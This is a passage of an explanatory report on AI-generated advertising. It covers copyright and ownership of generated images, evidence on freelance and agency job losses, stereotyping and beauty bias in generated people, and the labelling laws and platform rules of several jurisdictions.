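These lawsuits mostly target developers, but an advertiser can be liable for its own advertisement. Publishing a generated picture that is too close to a protected photograph or cartoon character can infringe copyright, even if the company had never seen the original. Copyright doesn't protect style, so a shampoo company can usually imitate a living illustrator's style legally. But if it names her in the prompt to avoid paying her, she has a fair moral complaint.

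A company can reduce both problems by choosing a model trained on licensed pictures. Adobe trained Firefly largely on its own stock library and offers some business customers protection against copyright claims. This doesn't fully resolve the artists' complaint, since some contributors objected that they had agreed to Adobe's terms before they could have imagined this use.

### Who owns an AI-made advertisement?

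Competitors may be able to copy a picture that a company generates with AI, because American copyright law requires a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this requirement in March 2025 in a case brought by the computer scientist Stephen Thaler, who had named his AI system as the sole author of a picture. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in March 2026.

The U.S. Copyright Office's January 2025 report matters more to most advertisers, because they would name themselves as the author. The Office concluded that writing prompts does not normally make someone the author of the output, because prompts don't give enough control over it. A person can still own what they add, such as their own text, creative changes to the picture or an original arrangement of several pictures. That month the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image made entirely of generated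 parts, because a person had selected and arranged them.

If the shampoo company publishes its generated image of a bottle on wet stone unchanged, a competitor may be free to reuse the stone, water and lighting. The competitor still can't use the brand name or logo, which trademark law protects. Such copying matters little for a banner that runs for a week, but a lot for a character the company wants to use for 20 years.

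In the Google beauty campaign, AI clearly raised clicks only when it created the whole picture. Such pictures may be harder to protect than human designs modified by AI, which still contain human work that the company can own. Companies that care about ownership should keep records of what their designers contributed.

### Copywriters, illustrators and agency staff

Freelance platforms provide the best evidence on jobs because clients post each piece of work separately, so researchers can count the posts. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises a study by Demirci and colleagues, who compared postings for work that AI can do with postings for more manual work. Relative to manual postings, writing and coding postings fell by 21% and image-creation postings fell by 17%. If manual postings had risen by 10%, for example, writing and coding postings would have fallen by about 13%.

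The comparison with manual work accounts for anything that changed demand for all freelancers equally, such as a general recession, but not for a shock that hit only marketing and technology budgets. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) notes that studies of whole economies have found limited effects and that some researchers doubt AI caused the declines in exposed work. The freelance data also ended in 2023, when the models were much weaker, and the 21% figure combines copywriters with programmers.

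*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by OpenAI and the freelance platform Upwork, gives more recent figures. From the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, content-writing postings fell at more than twice the rate of Upwork postings overall. The table shows changes over the following year, and its last column gives each change relative to the category's earlier share.

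| Type of work | Share of Upwork postings, first half of 2026 | Change in percentage points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.27% | −0.57 | −31% |
| Professional and business writing | 0.41% | −0.10 | −20% |
| Art and illustration | 1.10% | −0.14 | −11% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.47% | −0.14 | −1% |
| Digital marketing | 8.51% | +0.19 | +2% |
| Video and animation | 9.98% | +1.38 | +16% |
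| Marketing, PR and brand strategy | 1.31% | +0.20 | +18% |

Writing's share of postings fell the most, and writing is also the most common use of ChatGPT. Content writing made up 14.5% of the ChatGPT conversations that the researchers sampled. Clients may now write their own blog posts and product descriptions while still paying someone to edit a video or plan a campaign. In 43 of the 63 types of work, heavy ChatGPT use went with a falling share of postings, or light use with a rising one. But these figures are shares of postings, with no comparison group, so they don't show that AI caused the changes.

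Chin and colleagues also found that fixed budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related postings than for others in the same category and month. These are the budgets clients advertised, not what freelancers earned, and OpenAI and Upwork both benefit from the idea that AI creates well-paid freelance work. Someone who wrote product descriptions for ten years may not be able to build the marketing software that clients now want. The report cites research by Yiu and colleagues, who found that freelancers exposed to AI moved towards more valuable contracts, but that skills specific to their old field limited how far they could move.

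Skill may not protect workers much either. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites research in which top-rated freelancers lost as much work as the rest, and possibly more. One explanation is that clients who used to pay extra for excellent writing now accept adequate writing that costs almost nothing.

Freelancers can hardly refuse to use generative AI, because rivals who use it work faster. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) is based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing human tasks, jobs or demand, and 13 did both. Mostafizur Rahman, a designer, said AI took at most 15 minutes to make a logo that used to take three to five days. Thirty interviews can't show how much work has disappeared, but they do show why freelancers may use AI without welcoming it.

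The freelance data don't cover salaried agency staff, and much of what the public hears about them comes from company announcements. In December 2025 the advertising group Omnicom announced about 4,000 job cuts, but it had just bought its rival Interpublic, and a merger removes duplicate jobs with or without AI. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that AI was saving it about $10 million a year in marketing, including $6 million on producing images. This is better evidence that AI replaced paid work, but Klarna wanted to be seen as a leader in AI, and the dollar savings don't show how many people lost work. Companies can also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or stop hiring junior copywriters without announcing it.

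Defenders of the technology reply that cheaper advertising helps small firms and leads to more advertising overall, which creates other jobs. The growth in video work is consistent with this. But gains for video editors don't compensate illustrators, and nothing obliges the companies that save money to share it with the people who lose work. The reply is therefore an argument against banning the tools, but not against helping displaced workers retrain or paying artists for training data.

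### Who appears in generated advertisements

Generated advertisements can show a wider range of people than real ones, even though image models have a reputation for stereotyping. *The Face of Persuasion* (Aghazadeh and Kovashka, 2025) compared real advertisements with new ones from three image models. Each prompt gave only the message, in the form "I should do this because of that", such as using a deodorant because it is as fresh as mint. Software then estimated the race and gender of everyone in the pictures.

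| Advertisements | White | Black | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 73% | 13% | 64% |
| FLUX | 56% | 10% | 59% |
| DALL-E 3 | 60% | 2% | 75% |
| AuraFlow | 70% | 8% | 84% |
| AuraFlow, with a detailed description written by Llama 3 | 43% | 18% | 62% |

All four generated sets had a smaller share of White people than the real advertisements, but three also had a smaller share of Black people. AuraFlow showed Black people in 25% of cases when the subject was human rights and only 9% when it was clothing. Showing Black people much more often in advertisements about human rights than in ones about clothing is a stereotype, even if their overall share looks reasonable.

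The last two rows of the table come from the same image model. When a language model expanded the short message into a full description before the image was generated, the share of White people fell from 70% to 43% and the share of men from 84% to 62%. Companies therefore have a good deal of control over who appears in their pictures, and can't reasonably blame the model if a campaign shows mostly White men.

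All three image models date from 2023 or 2024, the real advertisements came mostly from Western countries, and software can misjudge a person's race. Some subjects had very few people, so the totals are more reliable than the figures for any single subject.

Stereotypes can also enter advertising when a company uses AI to choose between pictures. Aghazadeh and Kovashka made sets of advertisements that differed only in the race or gender of the main person, and asked models which was more persuasive. With GPT-4o as the judge, White people won 27% of the time and each of the other five racial groups won 14% to 16%, where an even split would have been about 17%. Another model chose a White woman over a Black woman in the same scene because she looked "more elegant". The preference for White people disappeared when the models judged written descriptions instead of pictures. A company that uses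 AI to shortlist its pictures could therefore end up with a less diverse set than it generated.

Text has similar problems. *Towards Equitable AI* (2025) gives the example of a slogan ChatGPT wrote when asked to promote a savings product to a man: "Savings made easy, man-style!" In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) had three language models write messages about energy and climate for readers of different ages and genders. Messages for men and young people were more assertive, while those for women and older people were warmer and more hedged. The differences grew when the prompt included a region and a theme, as a real campaign's prompt would. The messages didn't advertise products, but advertising copy could easily show the same differences.

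A model told only that the reader is a woman has to rely on generalisations about women when it writes for her. This weakens one defence marketers could offer, that they have always written differently for different groups and that doing so is wrong only if the differences are imaginary. Models also rely on generalisations about groups when they generate pictures of objects. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) analysed 8,000 generated images of products such as cars, laptops and backpacks, and found strikingly different designs depending on the group named in the prompt.

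### Is generating diverse models inclusion?

Levi's announced in 2023 that it would test AI-generated models to make its pictures more diverse. Critics asked why the company didn't hire diverse people instead.

Inclusion in advertising has at least two benefits. Shoppers see people who look like them, and people whom the industry used to reject get paid work and some influence over how it portrays them. AI-generated models can provide only the first benefit. Whether anyone is worse off depends on what the company would otherwise have done. Nobody loses a job when a small shop adds generated larger models to show dresses it would otherwise have shown on one thin model. But when a large brand generates a plus-size model instead of hiring one, a member of the group it is supposed to be including loses work.

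AI-generated images of diverse bodies are also a poor guide to fit. A shopper wants to know how a dress hangs on a body like hers, but a generated image shows only a prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the image misleads the customers it is supposed to include.

Women seem to notice the contradiction. Researchers at Southern Methodist University showed advertisements for an invented fashion brand to more than 700 American women. The advertisements promoted body positivity, the idea that people should accept bodies of every size. When they disclosed that the plus-size models were AI-generated, women considered the brand hypocritical and were less willing to buy from it, according to *AI models in body-positivity ads feels hypocritical; disclosures can help*. The reaction was milder when the advertisement gave concrete facts, such as sizes from XXS to 6XL. It disappeared when the brand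 added that the AI had learned only from licensed photographs of real people with diverse bodies. Few brands can truthfully say that about the image model they use, and those that can would still not have hired plus-size women to model.

Fashion's use of human models isn't an ideal standard of comparison. *Cultural evolution of human beauty standards* (2025) found that the industry has added a few larger models without changing its thin ideal, and that a disproportionate share of these larger models are not White. Hiring real people can also be a token gesture, but the people hired are paid.

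### Idealised faces and bodies

Image models generate faces that are more attractive than those of real people, even when not asked to. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) gave 27 image models prompts that named a job, a gender and an ethnic group or nationality but never mentioned looks. American adults rated the attractiveness of a sample of the faces from 1 to 7. Photographs of real people averaged 3.1. Faces from each of the 23 models with enough rated pictures averaged between 0.3 and 2.1 points higher, including those from 2026 models.

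Automated measures also rated generated White faces above generated Black and Nigerian ones. Because such measures can be biased, Alvero and colleagues also applied them to photographs. On their main measure, the gap between White and Black faces was 0.23 standard deviations in photographs and 0.61 in generated pictures, so the software's bias alone can't explain the larger gap. The University of Toronto's *U of T study asks AI to generate male and female body* reports that researchers coded 300 AI images and found that athletes were especially likely to have very low body fat.

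Seeing such pictures can affect how women feel about themselves. Researchers at Pepperdine University randomly assigned 303 American women aged 18 to 74 to look at Instagram photographs of AI-generated influencers, similar human influencers, or houses and rooms. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychology experiment compares how real and computer-generated influencers affect women across adulthood* that both kinds of influencer left women modestly less satisfied with their bodies than the houses and rooms did. Neither appeared to change their satisfaction with their faces or their interest in cosmetic surgery. The harm seems to come from idealised bodies rather than from AI. That doesn't excuse companies, but it suggests that going back to the usual human models wouldn't help.

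Labelling AI-generated pictures doesn't seem to protect viewers' body satisfaction. In *Filtering Trust* (2026), researchers showed 296 women ten AI-generated pictures of influencers and told only half the women about AI's role. Body satisfaction fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them. Every participant saw AI pictures, so the study can't show how much of the fall the pictures caused. In Axios's *The body image battle is real in 2026* (2026), Brooke Bennett, a body-image researcher at Clemson University, suggested why labels may not help: a woman may know that a picture is fake and still expect other people to judge her by it.

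A smaller study, *Examining How Viewing AI-Images Affects Body Dissatisfaction in Female College Students* (Kaplan, 2025), compared real and AI-generated pictures of celebrities and travel and found no significant effect. With 125 students in four groups, it could have detected only a large difference. All three experiments used social media pictures or celebrity images rather than product advertisements, and measured feelings straight after a single viewing, so they can't show what years of exposure to generated advertising would do.

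Generated faces may also change how people judge others. In a second experiment by Alvero and colleagues, 570 Americans rated job applicants. Some saw only real faces, while others saw a mix of real and AI-generated ones. Those who saw the AI faces put 72.5% of the same real applicants forward for an interview, compared with 77.4% in the other group. Lightly retouched photographs had no such effect. The researchers chose very attractive AI faces, so ordinary generated pictures might have less effect. But advertisers also pick the most attractive picture from many, and shoppers see far more of these pictures than the eight shown in the experiment.

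## What do laws and advertising platforms require?

New York, California, Pennsylvania, the European Union, China and India have adopted rules on labelling AI-made content that apply to at least some advertising. New York and California require a notice when an advertisement features a realistic AI-generated person. Pennsylvania requires one when AI gives a false impression of the product, and the EU requires one when an AI-made picture, video or voice could pass for real. A scan of Facebook and Instagram advertisements in September 2026 flagged some as AI-made, and hardly any of those mentioned AI in their text, though nobody knows how many needed a label.

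### How a label reaches the viewer

A disclosure label is a visible notice that AI made or altered what the viewer sees. Rijo (2026), in *AI disclosure label*, describes four steps that lead to one:

1. Creation: an AI tool makes the picture, and many tools also add a hidden mark. Google's SynthID puts a watermark in the picture itself, while the industry standard C2PA attaches a record of how someone made the file.
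2. Declaration: the advertiser or its agency tells the platform whether the advertisement contains AI material.
3. Detection: the platform reads any hidden marks and may also run software that looks for signs of AI.
4. Display: the platform shows the label as a caption, a tag or an entry in a menu.

A screenshot of an AI-made picture doesn't keep the picture's C2PA record. If a designer uses a screenshot and the company doesn't declare that the picture is AI-made, the platform can label it only if its detection software catches it.

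Hidden marks of this kind are called machine-readable marks because software can read them. They help platforms and investigators, but shoppers can't see them. For this reason, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) don't let advertisers use a mark in place of a label. Under EU law, the maker of the AI tool has to add the mark, and the company that uses the tool has to add the label.

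### The rules compared

The entries for New York and California come from the laws themselves, as published in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) and GovBuddy's *SB 1050* (2026). Stanciuc's *Pennsylvania AI ads law* (2026) describes Pennsylvania's act. The EU fines come from FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, and the dates for China and India come from Rijo.

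| | What triggers the duty | Who must comply | Wording | Penalty | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New York** | A realistic computer-made performer who isn't an identifiable person | The business that makes the advertisement, if it knows | Free, but conspicuous | $1,000, then $5,000 for each later violation | 9 June 2026 |
| **California** | A prominent AI-generated performer who isn't an identifiable person | Whoever creates the advertisement and has it published | "This performance features a synthetic performer", "no human performer is depicted" or similar | Counts as false advertising, a misdemeanour | 1 January 2027 |
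| **Pennsylvania** | AI content that gives a false impression of a product's nature, origin or authenticity | Advertisers who act knowingly, recklessly or wilfully | Must state that the advertisement contains content modified or generated using AI | Up to $3,000, plus legal costs | 21 December 2026 |
| **EU** | AI-made images, video or audio that could pass for real | The company that decides how to use the AI | Free, but clear from the first exposure | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026 |
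| **China** | AI-generated content | AI services, platforms and people who post the content | A visible label and a hidden mark | Depends on other laws | 1 September 2025 |
| **India** | Realistic AI-made images, video or audio of people or events | AI services and platforms; users of large platforms must declare it | A prominent label | The platform can lose its legal protection for users' posts | February 2026 |

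New York and California call an AI-made figure in an advertisement a "synthetic performer". New York's definition also covers figures made with ordinary software, but its law exempts audio advertisements. California's definition also covers voices. California requires a notice only if the performer demonstrates the product in the foreground, delivers the message or reacts to it, so a generated crowd in the background doesn't need one. Both states exempt advertisements that use AI only to translate a real performer's words, and advertisements for films or games that use the synthetic performer in the same way as the film or game does.

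An advertiser in New York has to add the notice even if the advertisement isn't misleading, as the law firm Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) points out. The law doesn't expressly let individuals sue, so the state's attorney general would probably enforce it, according to McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law*. A large brand might treat a $1,000 penalty as a minor expense, but in the EU a company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million.

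On 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the EU published the Digital Omnibus, a regulation that gave the makers of existing AI tools more time to add machine-readable marks. Tools on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026, while newer tools had to comply at once, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The duty to add visible labels still began on 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. Companies don't have to label content they published before then.

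Under the EU's AI Act, responsibility for labelling an advertisement depends on who decides to use AI. If a shampoo brand orders a commercial and lets its agency choose the production methods, the agency has to label it. If the brand decides to use an AI-generated model, the duty can fall on the brand. The Act does not require websites that only display the advertisement to label it. In New York, an advertiser is liable only if it actually knows that the performer is synthetic. Both approaches avoid punishing companies for something they had no part in, but they also give brands a reason not to ask how their agencies work.

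These rules can also apply to companies based elsewhere. The EU's rules cover a firm outside the EU if it directs its advertisement at people there. According to Reed Smith's *Fake performer, real penalty*, New York's law applies to most advertisements that use synthetic performers and may reach New Yorkers.

### Three examples

The next table shows whether each set of rules requires a notice about AI in three cases. In the first, a restaurant uses AI to retouch a photograph of a real meal. In the second, a shop shows a real coat on an AI-generated model who isn't based on a real person. In the third, a bookshop's chatbot recommends a book because a publisher paid for the recommendation.

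| | Retouched meal | Generated model in a real coat | Chatbot with a sponsored book |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New York** | No | Yes | No |
| **California** | No | Yes in a video, unclear for a still picture | No for text, possibly for a spoken recommendation |
| **Pennsylvania** | Only if it misleads about the meal | Only if it misleads about the coat | No for text |
| **EU** | Only if it could mislead about the meal | Yes | Yes, unless it is obvious that it's AI |
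| **China** | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| **India** | No for routine editing | Yes | No for text |

In the EU, whether the picture of the meal needs a label depends on what the restaurant changed. The European Commission regards colour correction, better lighting and a new background as minor changes that normally need no label. But a generated product image needs one if it could mislead people about the real product, for example by making it look more appealing. A restaurant can therefore normally brighten a photograph of a burger without labelling it, but adding a second layer of beef calls for a label, which would not make the exaggeration legal.

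Pennsylvania's law is harder to apply. *A New AI Disclosure Law from Pennsylvania* (2026), by the lawyer Libby O'Neill of Loeb & Loeb, describes two ways to read "false consumer perception". The law could require a label whenever a company uses AI to depict a product, or only when the picture also misrepresents the product. A misleading picture is probably already illegal under older rules, which the new law leaves in place, so adding a label is no defence. A restaurant that realised its picture was misleading would do better to replace it than to label it.

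Governor Josh Shapiro said the act's disclosure duty covered "any advertisement in the Commonwealth that uses AI technology", according to WHYY's *Pa. is taking aim at ‘AI slop’ in advertisements* (2026). However, the sponsor, Senator Nick Pisciottano, told WHYY that it applied only to AI content that creates a false perception. Another senator had objected that the bill "does not tell us false as compared to what", but neither chamber changed the wording, so courts will have to decide what it covers.

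The generated model is the clearest case for a label, because the New York and California laws are about figures like her. California's definition of an advertisement begins with "audio, video, or audiovisual" messages, so it may not cover still pictures. The EU's definition of a deep fake refers to "existing" persons, which the Commission interprets in its guidelines to include anyone who could plausibly exist. The guidelines aren't binding, though, and the EU's Court of Justice could take the word more literally and exclude an invented woman.

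The two American state laws require a notice for invented models, but not for a digital copy of a real model, such as those H&M announced, if viewers can recognise her. She doesn't count as a synthetic performer, even if she never wore the clothes in the picture. The EU requires a notice for these copies too, because its rules cover replicas of real people as well as invented ones.

In the EU, a company that provides a shopping chatbot under its own name must make sure shoppers can tell it is AI. None of the labelling rules in the table requires the chatbot to disclose that a publisher paid for a recommendation. General advertising and consumer law does require this, but in the book experiment "Sponsored" labels did little to make a chatbot less persuasive. The European Commission also expects AI agents to disclose whom they are acting for when they deal with people. A hotel clerk who receives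 a booking request from an agent would then know whom it represents, but the agent's own user wouldn't learn from this whether the agent earns a commission.

AI-written product descriptions mostly don't need visible labels in Europe and the three American states. Pennsylvania exempts text-only content, and the EU requires labels on text only when it informs the public about matters of public interest and no human has taken editorial responsibility for it. Makers of text tools must still add machine-readable marks in the EU, and OpenAI has begun to watermark ChatGPT's text there, according to Stanciuc.

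### What Google, Meta and TikTok require

Google automatically discloses AI use only for content made with its own tools, so advertisers have to declare any other AI use themselves. The setting for declaring it covers five Google advertising products. Rijo reports that for two of these products, advertisers who fill in the field through the API can't later reset it to blank.

Viewers have to open a menu to see Google's disclosure panel, so the panel alone would probably not meet the rules in California or the EU. California requires a notice to be "difficult to miss", and the EU requires that people can see it without taking any special steps. An advertiser who has filled in Google's form may therefore still need to put a notice in the advertisement itself.

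Since February 2024, Google has also required sellers to attach a metadata tag to AI-generated product images in Merchant Center, where shops list their goods. The tag is machine-readable, and shoppers don't see it.

Since February 2025, Meta has put an "AI info" label on advertisements that companies made or significantly edited with Meta's own generative tools. In September 2023, TikTok launched a label that people can apply to AI-generated content they post. In May 2024, it also began to read C2PA records in uploaded files and label those files automatically. Automatic labelling works even when people forget to declare their use of AI, but only if the record is still in the file when they upload it.

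Automatic labels can also be wrong. In May 2024 Meta introduced a "Made with AI" label, which appeared on genuine photographs retouched with tools such as Adobe's Generative Fill. A photographer who removed a distracting object from a real scene could get the same label as someone who had generated the whole picture. A hidden mark can show that somebody used an AI tool without showing how much the picture changed. After photographers complained, Meta changed the wording to "AI info" on 1 July. The new wording no longer implies that AI made the picture, but it also gives viewers less information.

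### Do advertisers comply?

The largest check so far suggests that very few advertisers disclose AI in the text of their advertisements. In September 2026, Resemble AI, an American company that sells detection software, scanned 37,768 images and videos from Facebook and Instagram advertisements. Its software flagged 3,379 (8.9%) as generated or manipulated with AI. Rijo (2026) reports in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* that only two of the flagged files came with advertising text that mentioned AI.

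Resemble AI searched Meta's public ad archive for the names of 509 companies, including Temu and Lufthansa. The search returned advertisements from the companies themselves, from retailers and from scammers using a brand's name to lure people. Scammers are unlikely to label their advertisements, so the result doesn't measure labelling by the brands themselves.

Resemble AI profits if advertisers and platforms worry about undisclosed AI. Detection software also makes mistakes. If the software wrongly flagged 3% of about 35,000 genuine files, roughly 1,000 of the 3,379 files it flagged would be false alarms. The company calls its rates a minimum because it didn't scan the sound in most of the videos and so could have missed AI content, but this doesn't account for genuine content flagged by mistake.

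Many of the flagged files also needed no label. Resemble AI judged that 70% of the fakes were photorealistic and that 46% showed a person. New York's law could apply only to the fakes that showed a person, and not to all of those, since some may be altered pictures of real people. The company couldn't find out where most of the advertisements had appeared, so many may never have reached New York or the EU. Some advertisers may also have put a notice inside the picture, where a count of advertising text would miss it.

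Even so, the number of disclosures is extremely low. If only one in ten of the flagged files needed a label, two disclosures would cover less than 1% of those roughly 338 files. The scan took place only three months after New York's law took effect and one month after the EU's rules did, so companies may still be adjusting.

Resemble AI also checked 971 files for metadata showing where they came from and found none in any of them, so platforms that depend on such metadata to apply labels would have missed them all. Either the AI tools hadn't added the metadata or it had been lost later, for instance when someone edited or uploaded the file.

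### The dispute over labelling duties

The advertising industry opposed California's law, arguing that it "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech", according to MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026). The American constitution protects advertising as speech, though less strongly than political speech. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require factual, uncontroversial information in advertisements if the requirement helps to prevent deception and isn't unduly burdensome. California's legislators described the notice in the law as "purely factual", probably with a constitutional challenge in mind.

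Adding one sentence to a video costs almost nothing, but finding out which of several thousand versions of an advertisement contain a generated person, and following different rules in each state, costs more. An advertisement in which a coat fits a generated model better than it would fit a real person could need both California's disclosure about the performer and Pennsylvania's about AI content. Labels may also reduce sales, as the Google beauty campaign suggests, though some people avoid labelled advertisements because they object to AI.

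Business groups have been more willing to accept narrow rules. The Pennsylvania Chamber of Business and Industry opposed an earlier bill because it could expose companies to lawsuits and wasn't limited to deceptive material (Fortune, 2024). In May 2026 the Chamber backed an amendment that focused the new bill on deceptive uses, according to *Support Amendment*, a memo by its government affairs director (Riggleman, 2026). The amendment removed the burden on honest advertisers, but it also helped produce a law that may mostly cover advertisements that were already illegal.

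The actors' union SAG-AFTRA sponsored the California bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The law doesn't ban generated figures or compensate anyone who loses work to them, so it helps performers only if viewers dislike the notice enough that companies hire people again. Governor Gavin Newsom praised the law for protecting workers, but its text mentions only deception. Opponents could use that difference to argue that the state wants to discourage the technology rather than inform shoppers.

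Supporters of consumer labelling reply that people need to know what they are looking at before they buy. Chris Pielli, who sponsored a broader bill in Pennsylvania, said in a statement from the state's House Democrats, "If it's AI, it has to say it's AI." Two advocacy groups, TechEquity Action and the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, supported California's law, while the Motion Picture Association opposed it, according to an analysis for the California Senate. Pielli's rule is easy to understand, and companies would not have to judge whether an advertisement might mislead. But retouched pictures would carry the same notice as invented ones, as they did under Meta's first label.

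A rule limited to synthetic performers avoids much of that problem, because a company can usually tell whether it hired the person in its advertisement. *California’s Senate Bill 1050 takes a narrower approach*, from the Reason Foundation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, notes that the bill adds one specific omission to the existing law without redefining deception. The drawback is that California requires an AI notice on an accurate commercial with a generated waiter but not on a generated picture of a burger twice its real size.
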